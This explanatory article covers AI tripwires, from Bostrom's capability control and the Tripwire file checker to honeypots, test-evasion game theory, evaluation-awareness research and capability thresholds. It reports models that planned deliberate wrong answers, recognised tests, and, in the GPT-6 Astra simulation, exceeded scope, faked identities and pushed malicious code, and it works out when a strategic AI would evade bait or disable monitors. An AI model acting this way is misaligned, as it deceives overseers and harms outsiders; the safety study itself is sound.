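# Tripwires for AI systems: how they test, shut down and record, and whether they could hold a superintelligence

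## What an AI tripwire is and where the idea comes from

In AI safety, a tripwire is a mechanism that tests or monitors an AI system and automatically shuts it down if it meets a condition the developers set beforehand. The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists tripwires among the ways people might keep control of an AI far more capable than they are. The word now covers many kinds of checks, from programs that look for code running where it should not to regular tests of what a system can do.

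Suppose a laboratory is testing an AI on a computer cut off from the outside world, an arrangement researchers call boxing. The AI finds what looks like a working network connection. The connection is a dummy that the AI doesn't need for its task, and a separate circuit monitors it. When the AI tries to send data through it, the circuit cuts the power. The developers then have a log of the last minutes before the shutdown and good reason to examine the system closely before they run it again. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) recommends that anyone designing such fake escape paths consult research on honeypots, the decoys that security specialists set for intruders.

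The arrangement has four parts. The test produces evidence about the system. Here the test is a false connection, while other tripwires use an exam or a sensor. The trigger is the rule that turns the evidence into a decision, in this case "any data sent, however little". The shutdown is the step that stops the machine. The record is the logs and saved state that people can use afterwards to work out what happened.

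Bostrom defines a tripwire as a mechanism that "performs diagnostic tests on the system (possibly without its knowledge)" and shuts it down if it finds signs of dangerous activity (quoted in English in a Danish master's thesis, *Superintelligens eksistentialistisk katastrofe og kontrolproblemet*). *Tripwire*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, describes a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (goals at odds with the ones the makers intended) and shuts the AI down. Neither definition mentions keeping a record, though developers learn very little from a triggered tripwire without one. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) do insist on a record in *The AGI Containment Problem*. They want the AI to have no control over its log files and no awareness of them, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation that really took place.

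A tripwire shuts an AI system down according to a rule its developers set in advance, without needing a further decision from them. An ordinary off-switch depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, judging it serious enough to stop the system, and reaching the switch in time. An alarm also follows a preset rule, but it only alerts someone, and the system keeps running until that person acts.

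Some of Bostrom's readers have wondered why people couldn't just switch the machine off. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 13* (2014), notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes a review by Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought about pulling the plug by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". According to International Business Times' *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom answered in a TED talk that people may have grown dependent on the system by then, and asked, "where is the off switch to the internet?" Clegg is surely right about a single machine in a room with attentive staff, but his remedy weakens as more of ordinary life depends on the machine. A tripwire can shut the machine down when staff are unsure or slower than the software, but it doesn't solve the problem of dependence.

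### Why an AI might resist being switched off

The proposal stems from a worry about superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, including strategy, persuasion and hacking. Its makers would need a way to get it to do what they want, a challenge Bostrom calls the control problem. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains it through the principal-agent problem of economics. Somebody who hires an agent to find a house cannot tell how many houses the agent visited, and the agent may care more about the fee than about finding the right house. Company owners have the same problem with managers, and reduce it by paying them in shares. Engineers who build an advanced AI are in a similar position, except that the AI may eventually outwit every arrangement for keeping it honest. Watching its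 conduct is an unreliable safeguard, since a system might behave well while it is weak and turn on its makers once it can win, a scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

The usual argument for why it would turn on them is that a shutdown would make it less likely to achieve its goal. This doesn't require malice or a fear of death. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, will make more if it keeps running than if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. For most goals, the AI would put its chance of success higher if it keeps running (*p*) than if it is shut down (*q*). Any way of blocking the shutdown is then worth taking if it lowers the chance of success from *p* by less than *p* − *q*.

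*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work for the idea that an advanced AI would develop certain subgoals under almost any final goal. These subgoals, known as "basic AI drives", include self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. They pose a problem for tripwires. Babcock and colleagues reasoned in 2016 that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass even if it lacks the property being tested for, and to take over the test environment if it can. They therefore remarked that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves."

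The writer Kevin Kelly, whom Grace also quotes, is unconvinced. He finds it highly improbable that engineers would program an AI so that nobody could alter it, and he regards an AI locking out its makers as one possibility among many. His point about engineers misses the argument, which is that an AI would resist alteration because of the goal they gave it, whether or not they intended the resistance. His doubt that every AI would resist is more reasonable, since the argument applies only to a system that plans ahead, understands that it could be shut down and has some means of preventing it. Babcock and colleagues themselves claim it for a wide range of motivational systems but "certainly not *all*". They still keep the drives as a planning assumption in their later paper, arguing that even a false thesis can mark the upper bound of the difficulty.

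### Bostrom's four methods of capability control

Bostrom divides the remedies into two groups. Motivation selection shapes an AI's goals, and capability control limits what it can do. Developers would have to apply either kind before the AI becomes superintelligent, because they may be unable to constrain it afterwards. Tripwires are a form of capability control, as are boxing, incentive methods and stunting.

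Boxing confines the AI so that it can affect the outside world only through narrow channels. The box may be physical, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, or informational, such as a text terminal that lets the AI answer only yes or no. The person who reads the answers is still a weak point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, played a boxed AI in an informal experiment and talked his human gatekeepers into letting him out, although they had a financial reason to refuse.

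Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, which Danaher finds the most interesting, an AI values only secret number sequences, or reward tokens, which its keepers hand out one at a time. The first token brings 99% of all the utility the AI can get, the second brings 99% of what remains, and so on. Everything beyond the next token is therefore worth at most a hundredth of what is left. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating carries a risk below 1%, no long-range plot is worth the extra risk. The AI cooperates as long as it believes those figures and trusts the people who hold the tokens. Bostrom suspects that it might not, and might take dangerous precautions against their mistakes.

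Stunting means giving an AI slow hardware, a small memory or limited information. The difficulty is choosing how much to stunt it. With too little stunting, the AI may find a way to make itself more intelligent, and with too much it is "just another piece of dumb software". Limiting its information is also less safe than it looks, because a sharp enough reasoner might infer a great deal about the world from data on peptide chemistry alone.

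Tripwires need less from the AI than incentives do. A penalty deters only a system that knows of it and believes in it, whereas a tripwire should work just as well on one that has no idea what its keepers forbid. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds:

- A behaviour tripwire responds to what the system does. Detectors around a boxed AI might look for attempts at radio communication, or for any other attempt to breach the containment.
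- An ability tripwire responds to what the system proves able to do. An automatic test runs at frequent intervals over various skills, and a score near the danger zone stops the project. So does an unexpectedly high rate of improvement, even if the scores are still low.
- A content tripwire responds to what goes on inside the system. Bostrom's example is a change in how the AI represents its final values, which would set off an automatic shutdown and a review.

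The three kinds of tripwire differ in how early they could act. A behaviour tripwire fires only after the AI has made its attempt, so the shutdown has to work faster than whatever the attempt set in motion. An ability tripwire could stop a system that is capable of doing wrong but hasn't done so. A content tripwire is meant to fire after the system has formed an intention but before it acts, which requires a reliable reading of the system's internal processing.

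Bostrom thinks tripwires are useful mainly during development and alongside other methods. He doubts that they could hold a full superintelligence, which might subvert them in an unforeseen way. He also expects trouble from developers, who may lose patience with a mechanism that keeps stopping their work. Grace is more critical. To her, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without giving anyone a safe way to use its full capacity, so a careless project could overtake a careful one. She compares these methods to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for something better, but she allows that this may be too pessimistic, since an AI under control might still do valuable work. The comparison seems apt for tripwires, because a trip gives developers time and some information, and the value of both depends on whether they have a better design to try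 next.

### From file checking to AI containment

The name was used in computing before any of this. On 2 November 1992, Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released a program called Tripwire, after a series of break-ins across the internet had left administrators searching for hidden entrances left by intruders. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) explains that the program computes a short fingerprint from the contents of each important file and stores it. Later, perhaps once a day, it computes the fingerprints again and reports any that have changed. The name came from "trap files", which an administrator could plant so that opening one would reveal a snooping intruder.

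This first Tripwire was an alarm. Its designers believed it should report changes but never make any, and they left the response to the administrator. ATP, another file checker of the period, could carry out lists of actions by itself when it found an altered file, so both alerting a human and acting without one were already options in 1993.

Kim and Spafford also had to consider intruders who knew about the detector. An intruder who could rewrite the stored fingerprints could defeat it, so they advised keeping the fingerprints on read-only media. An intruder might also forge a file whose fingerprint matched the original's. With a 16-bit fingerprint, an ordinary workstation needed 0.42 seconds to find an altered file that would pass for the original login program. With 32 bits, it needed four hours. Against one 128-bit method, 130 workstations searched for several weeks and found no match.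 A detector is about as reliable as a clean reading is hard to fake, and in the AI case the program being monitored may itself have a motive to fake one.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom took up automatic shutdown for AI in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper on "oracles", AIs that their makers confine to answering questions. In their version, the AI runs in a simulated world, and a "dumb" process monitors that world and ends the run if the AI breaks certain conditions. A clever system might persuade a human guard, but it can hardly persuade a program that only compares a reading with a limit. However, such a simple program catches only what someone thought to specify.

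By 2016, the idea had reached people who think in terms of software security. Babcock and colleagues were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs at a roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. They counted "any runtime check that the AGI seems to be operating correctly" as a tripwire. This includes assert statements, which halt a program when something that should be true is false, and intrusion detection systems that stop execution and notify the developers when the AGI gets out of part of its containment. They wrote that the AGI should be unable to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail. Both conditions are similar to the read-only fingerprints.

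Their 2017 paper divides tripwires by what the builder has to understand. A *semantic* tripwire responds to the contents of the AGI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A *technical* tripwire responds only to features of the AGI's execution that do not depend on its algorithm, such as whether it has modified itself or whether code is running in the wrong place. Bostrom's content tripwires are semantic, and his detectors around the box are technical.

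To build a semantic tripwire, developers must know the algorithms and data structures in which the system's thoughts occur, and in 2017 the algorithms of a future AGI mostly did not exist. Babcock and colleagues therefore advised researchers to work on technical tripwires, which developers can install before they understand how the system reasons. They also advised research on where to place tripwires so that an AGI able to read its own memory could not study them. But a system could work on a harmful plan for a long time without modifying itself or running unexpected code, and a purely technical tripwire would not detect this.

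## Watching behaviour and setting bait

A behaviour tripwire responds to an AI's actions, not its plans. Developers build one in four steps, each of which can fail in its own way: they list the actions the system must never take, place detectors where those actions would leave a trace, record what normal operation looks like, and set any forbidden departure from it to trigger a shutdown.

The list has to name events that a simple program can recognise, such as a connection to an outside address or a change to a particular file. A rule like "do no harm" is useless for this purpose. The detectors will miss whatever the developers leave off the list. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory to study AIs that might try to pass their tests. They model the gaps in the list by giving the AI a third option besides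 complying and defecting, called pretending, in which it does whatever best serves its own ends without any risk of detection. In this model, a misaligned AI always either pretends or defects, and a better list only reduces what it can gain by pretending.

The detectors must be where the AI cannot alter them. Babcock and colleagues envisage several layers of containment, in which the AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking every layer inside it. Ideally, they would put the detectors further out, so that an AI that gets through the innermost layer sets off a detector it hasn't had a chance to study. The AI also loses whatever progress it had made when it is shut down. Without a shutdown, it could keep trying to escape for months and lose nothing when an attempt failed.

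The original Tripwire program checks file integrity, which is a simple case of comparing a system with a baseline. It stores a fingerprint, or hash, of each file, then later recomputes the hashes and compares them. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) explains that the baseline also holds each file's size, owner and permissions, and that the administrator decides which of these may change. For example, a log file may grow, but its owner should stay the same. The program reports only the changes that the administrator hasn't allowed.

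This would be a tripwire in the AI sense if it triggered a shutdown instead of a report. The protected files might hold the AI's own code, its permissions and the settings of its monitors.

It is hard to choose which changes a checker should ignore. Kim and Spafford thought that a checker that printed 300 lines a day for every machine would defeat its own purpose, because no administrator could keep reading them. But every exception that shortens the report can also hide a change that matters.

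The baseline goes out of date, too. The designers at first offered no easy way to update it. *Writing, Supporting, and Evaluating Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) explains that an intruder could exploit an automatic update to get altered files into the baseline. Testers objected that their files changed all the time for good reasons, and after some months the designers gave in. An AI under development also changes constantly. The people monitoring it could leave the baseline alone and put up with false alarms, or update it so often that they might approve a bad change along with the good ones.

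A baseline can also be wrong from the start. Many administrators took theirs from a machine they believed to be clean, because reinstalling everything from the vendor's disks was too much trouble. At one site, that machine was the first one the intruders had attacked, so the program compared tampered files with tampered files and found that they matched. Developers would have the same problem if they recorded an AI's "normal" behaviour after it had begun to misbehave.

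### Honeypots

A detector of this kind can respond only when the system does something forbidden. A dangerous system may go months without a good opportunity to do so, and its operators learn little about it in the meantime. A honeypot, such as the dummy network connection in the earlier laboratory example, provides a fake opportunity, and the system exposes itself if it takes it.

Kim and Spafford had hoped that administrators would make wide use of the trap files that gave Tripwire its name. Such a file might be called "master-passwords" and contain nothing of value. Ordinary users would have no reason to open it, so anyone who did was probably looking for passwords. The administrator doesn't have to define normal use, because the bait gets almost none. By 1994, however, Kim and Spafford had not heard of anyone using trap files successfully.

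Honeypots for AI work the same way. OpenAI built one to test its model GPT-6 Astra, using some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model proves it succeeded by finding a hidden "flag". OpenAI hid a second flag in the software that runs the test. A model that went after the second flag would be attacking the test instead of solving the problem.

*We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a post by the forum user Ozyrus, proposes setting bait outside the laboratory for AI agents that nobody is supervising, because they escaped or because someone let them loose on the internet. The bait would be something very valuable to such an agent but of little use to an honest business, such as computing power sold without identity checks. Ozyrus would set both crude and subtle traps and use them together as a "threat barometer". Visits to only the crude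 traps would indicate that rogue agents were still at an early stage, while activity in the subtle ones would be a serious warning. He would start now, while there are few such agents, to learn the background level of activity.

If the subtle traps caught nothing, that might mean that no advanced agents exist, but it might also mean that they recognise the traps or have found better sources of computing power. Ozyrus concedes this, but argues that weaker rogue agents are dangerous too, and that the mere possibility of traps would make any agent waste effort on avoiding them. That seems right for the weaker agents, which are also the most likely to take the bait. A honeypot on the open internet can only raise an alarm, because whoever runs it has no control over the machine the agent is running on. Human criminals also like anonymous computing power, so somebody would have to work out whether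 a person or an AI had taken the bait.

One commenter pointed to AI Labyrinth, a service from the internet company Cloudflare, as an existing example. Ozyrus thought it was promising but aimed more at crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, than at rogue agents. Other commenters worried that the discussion might end up in a future AI's training data and teach it to expect traps.

Administrators had the same worry about Tripwire, and one of them hid it behind three layers of scripts so that intruders would not notice it running. Kim and Spafford doubted that this was necessary or even desirable. Spafford had heard of an underground publication that warned intruders to take special care with machines running Tripwire, and they thought that advertising that a machine ran Tripwire, even falsely, might avert attacks. Keeping a trap secret makes it more likely to catch intruders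 but less likely to deter them.

### What a clean record proves

By 1994, thousands of sites were running Tripwire, but its designers, Kim and Spafford, knew of only seven cases in which it had alerted anyone to an intruder. When break-ins surged across the internet early that year, Spafford asked publicly whether any site running the program had been broken into, and nobody reported one. He and Kim considered six explanations. Intruders might have given up, or found these sites uninteresting. Victims might be keeping quiet, or people who installed Tripwire might be unusually careful in other ways. Intruders might also have broken in before anyone made the baseline, or learned to alter files without changing the fingerprints.

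The two thought that careful administrators were the most likely explanation and that unchanged fingerprints were almost impossible. But either of the last two possibilities would mean that Tripwire was missing intruders, and the silence alone could not rule that out.

Developers control the number of honeypot trials, so they can estimate an upper limit on how often an AI would take the bait, even if it never does so in testing. Suppose an AI meets the same kind of bait *n* times, that the trials are independent, and that it takes the bait with probability *p* each time. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest *p* that such a record leaves plausible. For small *p*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this 95% confidence bound the rule of three.

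Three hundred clean trials are therefore consistent with a bite rate of up to 1%. An AI with that rate would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without biting. If it later met 10,000 real opportunities, it would take about 100 of them. Developers would need some 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one bite in 10,000.

Even then, the bound covers only situations like the trials. Three hundred trials with dummy network connections reveal little about what the AI would do with a stolen password. The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one scenario may count as far fewer trials, because a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the rest.

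Such testing also assumes that a misaligned AI misbehaves at a fixed rate. Kovařík and colleagues examine this assumption with an imaginary coding assistant that its makers think is 50% likely to be misaligned. They run 1,000 tests, and will deploy it for 10,000 tasks only if it never writes deliberately insecure code during testing. If a misaligned assistant wrote such code on a fixed 1% of tasks, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing every test. A clean record would then lower the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. This reasoning is sound as long as the rate is fixed, but a strategic AI would vary it.

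### Why bait has to look real

A strategic agent takes the bait when it expects to gain by doing so, which depends on whether it thinks it is in a test. Suppose a bad agent gains *G* if it acts unobserved and loses *L* if it acts in a test and its makers catch it. If it gives probability *q* to being in a test, its expected gain from acting is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, which is positive only if *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

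With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the limit is 10%. An agent that considers a test and a real opportunity equally likely has *q* at 50%, and it abstains because it would lose 4 on average by acting. If it then notices a detail that is 20 times as common outside tests as inside them, the odds of a test fall from 1:1 to 1:20. That puts *q* at 1/21, or just under 5%, so the agent acts. During tests, the detail is usually missing, which if anything makes the agent more suspicious, so it abstains. Its makers therefore see no misbehaviour in tests, even though the agent will misbehave once it gets a real opportunity.

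A system can behave this way without reasoning about anything. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Wilke and colleagues evolved digital organisms and tried to weed out the ones that copied themselves too quickly. The experimenters checked the copying rate at particular times, and the organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly at all other times.

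The obvious remedy is to make the bait indistinguishable from a real opportunity, but then the agent with the 10% limit, with *q* still at 50%, abstains every time. It does no harm, which is valuable, but its makers don't learn that it is bad. If they test less because of the clean record, so that only one opportunity in fifty is bait, and the agent learns of the change, *q* drops to 2% and it acts. It also acts if the prize is large enough. A chance to disable its monitors for good might be worth 91 to the agent, which would raise its limit to 91%. An agent that abstained from everything smaller at 50% would take this chance, which is a small-scale version of the treacherous turn.

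The bait will therefore expose the agent only if the agent thinks the opportunity is probably real. Developers can try to convince it by including details it associates with real use. This may become less effective over time, because an agent that knows its developers do this has reason to trust those details less.

Kovařík and colleagues work out what the misaligned coding assistant would do if it could not tell tests from deployment at all. It would have to use the same probability of defecting, *p*, on every task. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, and if it passes, it will defect about 10,000*p* times. The expected number of defections is the product of the two, which is largest when *p* is 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing, and defects about ten times if it does. With ten times as many tests, the best *p* would be about a tenth as large,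 and the assistant would still have about a 37% chance of passing but would then defect only about once. More testing therefore limits the damage but doesn't make the makers more likely to catch the assistant.

This calculation assumes that the assistant gains nothing from honest work. If it valued an honestly completed task at more than about a thousandth of a defection, its best *p* under the formula would be zero. It would pass every test and behave perfectly for all 10,000 tasks, and nobody would discover that it was misaligned.

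Actual tests fall somewhere between perfect bait and obvious bait. In another version of the model, the AI occasionally sees a sign that could occur only in deployment, or only in a test. If deployment usually contains such a sign, the AI can comply until it sees one, and no number of extra tests will catch it. If tests usually contain one, the AI takes the absence of a sign as evidence that the situation is real. It then stops complying, and its makers catch it on the occasions when it is wrong. In this model, at least, an occasional clumsy test does less harm than a feature of deployment that no test can imitate.

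### Can current models tell?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews the early evidence. In 2024, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3 Opus had remarked, unprompted, on being tested during an information-finding exercise. Needham and colleagues (2025) then systematically studied how models distinguish tests from real use. In the same year, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave transcripts of tests to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could pick out the ones that probed its alignment and often identify their exact purpose.

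Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model changed its behaviour because it suspected a test. After reading that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, Claude 3.7 planned to give some wrong answers on purpose. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted correct answers, which on their own showed no sign of the earlier plan.

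Developers cannot rely on models to say when they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested that awareness was declining.

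How useful this recognition would be to a bad agent depends on how often the model also mistakes real work for a test, which the 45.5% does not measure. A model that flagged 45.5% of tests and 40% of ordinary sessions would barely be able to tell them apart. In the example with *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, an agent that starts with even odds of being in a test will act only on a cue that is more than nine times as common outside tests as in them.

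*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in every one. Its AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, meaning it would rate a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a fairly weak signal on average, but a patient agent can wait for the rare situation that is unmistakably real.

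Some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that manipulate that awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes how Schoen and colleagues (2025), in a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, added thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning or removed them. Either change altered how often the model acted covertly. This is better evidence than a correlation between awareness and good conduct, which might exist only because more capable models have more of both. The paper also cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggesting that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even if they never mention a test.

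### Making tests harder to recognise

A model may recognise a test from its environment or from the task itself. In November 2025, AISI reported progress in reducing the clues in the environment. It had improved its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. It then asked models to judge transcripts, either by choosing the more test-like of two or by classifying one at a time. The models could not reliably tell real deployment from ordinary tasks run in the scaffold, but they could still tell alignment tests from harmless real work.

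Even with better software, the task itself may reveal that it is a test. An alignment test tempts the model to misbehave, which most real work rarely does, and more attractive bait makes the task look less like ordinary work.

Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models with a scaffold and found that none of the models could reliably tell its transcripts from real deployment data. They varied the reason given for the research, the type of activity, how much freedom the model had, and whether it faced replacement. They still list evaluation awareness and the range of scenarios as limitations of the study.

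Another AISI result from the same month makes the transcript tests look less reassuring. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, and took precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. An agent can search its environment for clues that are unavailable to a model judging a finished transcript. If it learns that a testing institute is running it, realistic tasks will do little to convince it that the situation is real.

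Kovařík and colleagues expect a contest between researchers and the AIs they test, since a more capable AI would help build realistic tests but would also be better at seeing through them. They compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make convincing fakes and another learns to spot them, and they leave open who will win. Their past cases of undermined tests include a similar contest in computer security, where viruses are designed to avoid honeypots and antivirus companies respond with more sophisticated ones.

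### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated supply chain

In September 2026, AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that used a simulated internet as bait. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model had a cybersecurity task with a limited scope, and the researchers tested whether it would go beyond that scope and attack outsiders. They were looking in particular for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. They had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the model could not reach any live system.

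Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. GPT-5.5, an older model, completed no attacks, but Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* notes that AISI gave it fewer runs. By the rule of three, even zero attacks in 50 runs, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%, about the same as Sol's.

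Ambiguous instructions may account for part of Astra's rate. When AISI spelled out that anything it had not listed was out of scope, attacks became much rarer, though Astra still completed some. But ambiguity can't explain all of it, because Astra often acknowledged the scope in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. It often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when its own reasoning noted that a human probably hadn't written it.

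AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave better, as a bad agent does in the inequality above, or worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The 29.2% could therefore be higher or lower than Astra's real-world rate, and AISI concludes only that such behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in 2026 in which AI agents with access to the open internet took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later analysed why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Mythos 5 and Astra are different models from different companies, so the incident is not evidence of Astra's rate, but it does show that models of this generation can pursue such attacks outside simulations.

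OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's figures and AISI's can both be correct, because everyday coding rarely offers an opening for a supply-chain attack, and even 54,000 such tasks are little evidence of what a model does when it gets one. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

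The problem appears to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. He thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. A comparison of two models can't support "always". But if he is even roughly right about the direction, a lower attack rate from a later Astra in the same simulation could mean that the model is safer or that it has recognised the test, and AISI couldn't determine which from the rate alone.

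## Testing for dangerous abilities

A behaviour tripwire fires only if developers see an AI misbehave, and a model that recognises a test may behave well during it. An ability tripwire instead depends on what the system can do, regardless of its goals.

To build a tripwire, developers first choose a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. They then look for a test that any system would pass before it had that ability, such as a set of easier break-ins. They set a trip level for the test, repeat it on a schedule, and stop the system if its score reaches that level or climbs faster than they expected.

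A test of the dangerous ability itself would be more accurate, but it would come too late, because a system that passes it is already dangerous. The easier test is informative mainly when the system fails, since a system that can't manage the easy break-ins can't manage the hard ones either. A pass shows only that the system may be getting close to dangerous, so an ability tripwire will stop some systems that are still harmless.

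### Setting the trip level

The trip level has to leave room for whatever the system gains between tests and while people respond. Suppose its ability doubles every *D* months, the tests come every *T* months, and the developers need *R* months after a bad result to stop the system or secure it. In the worst case, the system scores just under the trip level, *L*, and passes. At the next test its ability is 2^(*T*/*D*) times as great, and by the end of the response it has reached *L* × 2^((*T*+*R*)/*D*). The developers want that to be no higher than the dangerous level, *X*, so they need

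*L* ≤ *X* × 2^(−(*T*+*R*)/*D*).

With a doubling time of four months, the highest safe trip levels, as a share of the dangerous level and rounded down, are:

| Time between tests | Immediate response | Response takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 70% |
| 3 months | 59% | 50% |
| 6 months | 35% | 29% |
| 12 months | 12% | 10% |

*T* and *R* appear in the formula only as a sum, so shortening the response by a month has the same effect as shortening the time between tests by a month.

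One widely used measure of AI ability is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates these horizons, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives their doubling time as roughly four months. Suppose developers decided that a model would be dangerous once it could complete 40-hour hacking tasks half the time. If they tested every quarter and could respond at once, they would have to stop the model when its horizon reached just under 24 hours, because it could reach 40 before the next test. With half-yearly tests, the limit would be 14 hours.

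Task length is only an indirect measure of danger. A model that can complete week-long programming projects might know nothing useful about pathogens, and twenty short answers from another model might give someone all the information needed to poison people. The formula also works only on a scale where doubling is meaningful. A model that gets 60% of the questions right can't double its score, so developers who use an ordinary exam have to work out separately how exam scores relate to ability.

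The doubling time comes from past models and may be out of date. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, and a developer who relied on it would set the trip level for quarterly tests at 74% of the dangerous level. If ability was in fact doubling every four months, the system could be 25% above the dangerous level by the next test. Bostrom's other trigger, unexpectedly fast improvement, is therefore useful, because a surprising rise suggests that the trip level is too high.

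### Which abilities deserve a tripwire

The idea entered AI policy through "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to delay a model that has a given ability unless certain precautions are in place. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) proposed a list of such abilities for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, but hadn't explained how they chose their thresholds. Karnofsky didn't blame them, since proper research might have taken years. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

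He looked for abilities that could plausibly arrive soon and lead to enormous harm. His rough standard was a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. An AI that became very good at fraud would be alarming but might fall short of this standard, because banks would probably respond to the early cases by improving their defences before the losses grew that large.

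Karnofsky also wanted the precautions to be difficult. If a cheap measure removes a risk, a company might as well take it straight away, whereas strong protection against theft of a model may need years of preparation. Finally, he wanted each description to be precise enough that somebody could design a test from it. He ended up with six candidates:

- advising a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
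- raising the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states to the level of a well-funded team of top experts;
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar;
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
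- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it.

He thought the case for catastrophic damage was probably weaker for the two hacking abilities than for some of the others. Yet hacking was the first area in which OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached the company's highest threshold. That doesn't prove him wrong, because he was estimating the damage each ability could do, not which one models would reach first.

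Karnofsky's main contribution to testing is the *limit eval*, the hardest evaluation of an ability that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For the weapons tripwire, an AI might guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. For state hacking, specialists like those a middling state employs could use the AI to attempt very difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to it. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability outside a controlled test. But there would be no practical way left to find out, so he wants developers to assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

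A limit eval is too slow and expensive to run every month, but developers can use it to choose cheaper tests. They can test a model on any task it would have to master before it could pass the limit eval. A model that fails such a task would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. In the formula, these cheaper tests keep *T* short. However, if a company insists on running a limit eval before it responds, *R* grows by the months the eval takes.

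### What the company thresholds trigger

Companies' thresholds mostly lead to milder consequences than the shutdown Bostrom had in mind, and people decide whether a model has crossed one. The thresholds are therefore closer to alarms, with promises about how the company will respond.

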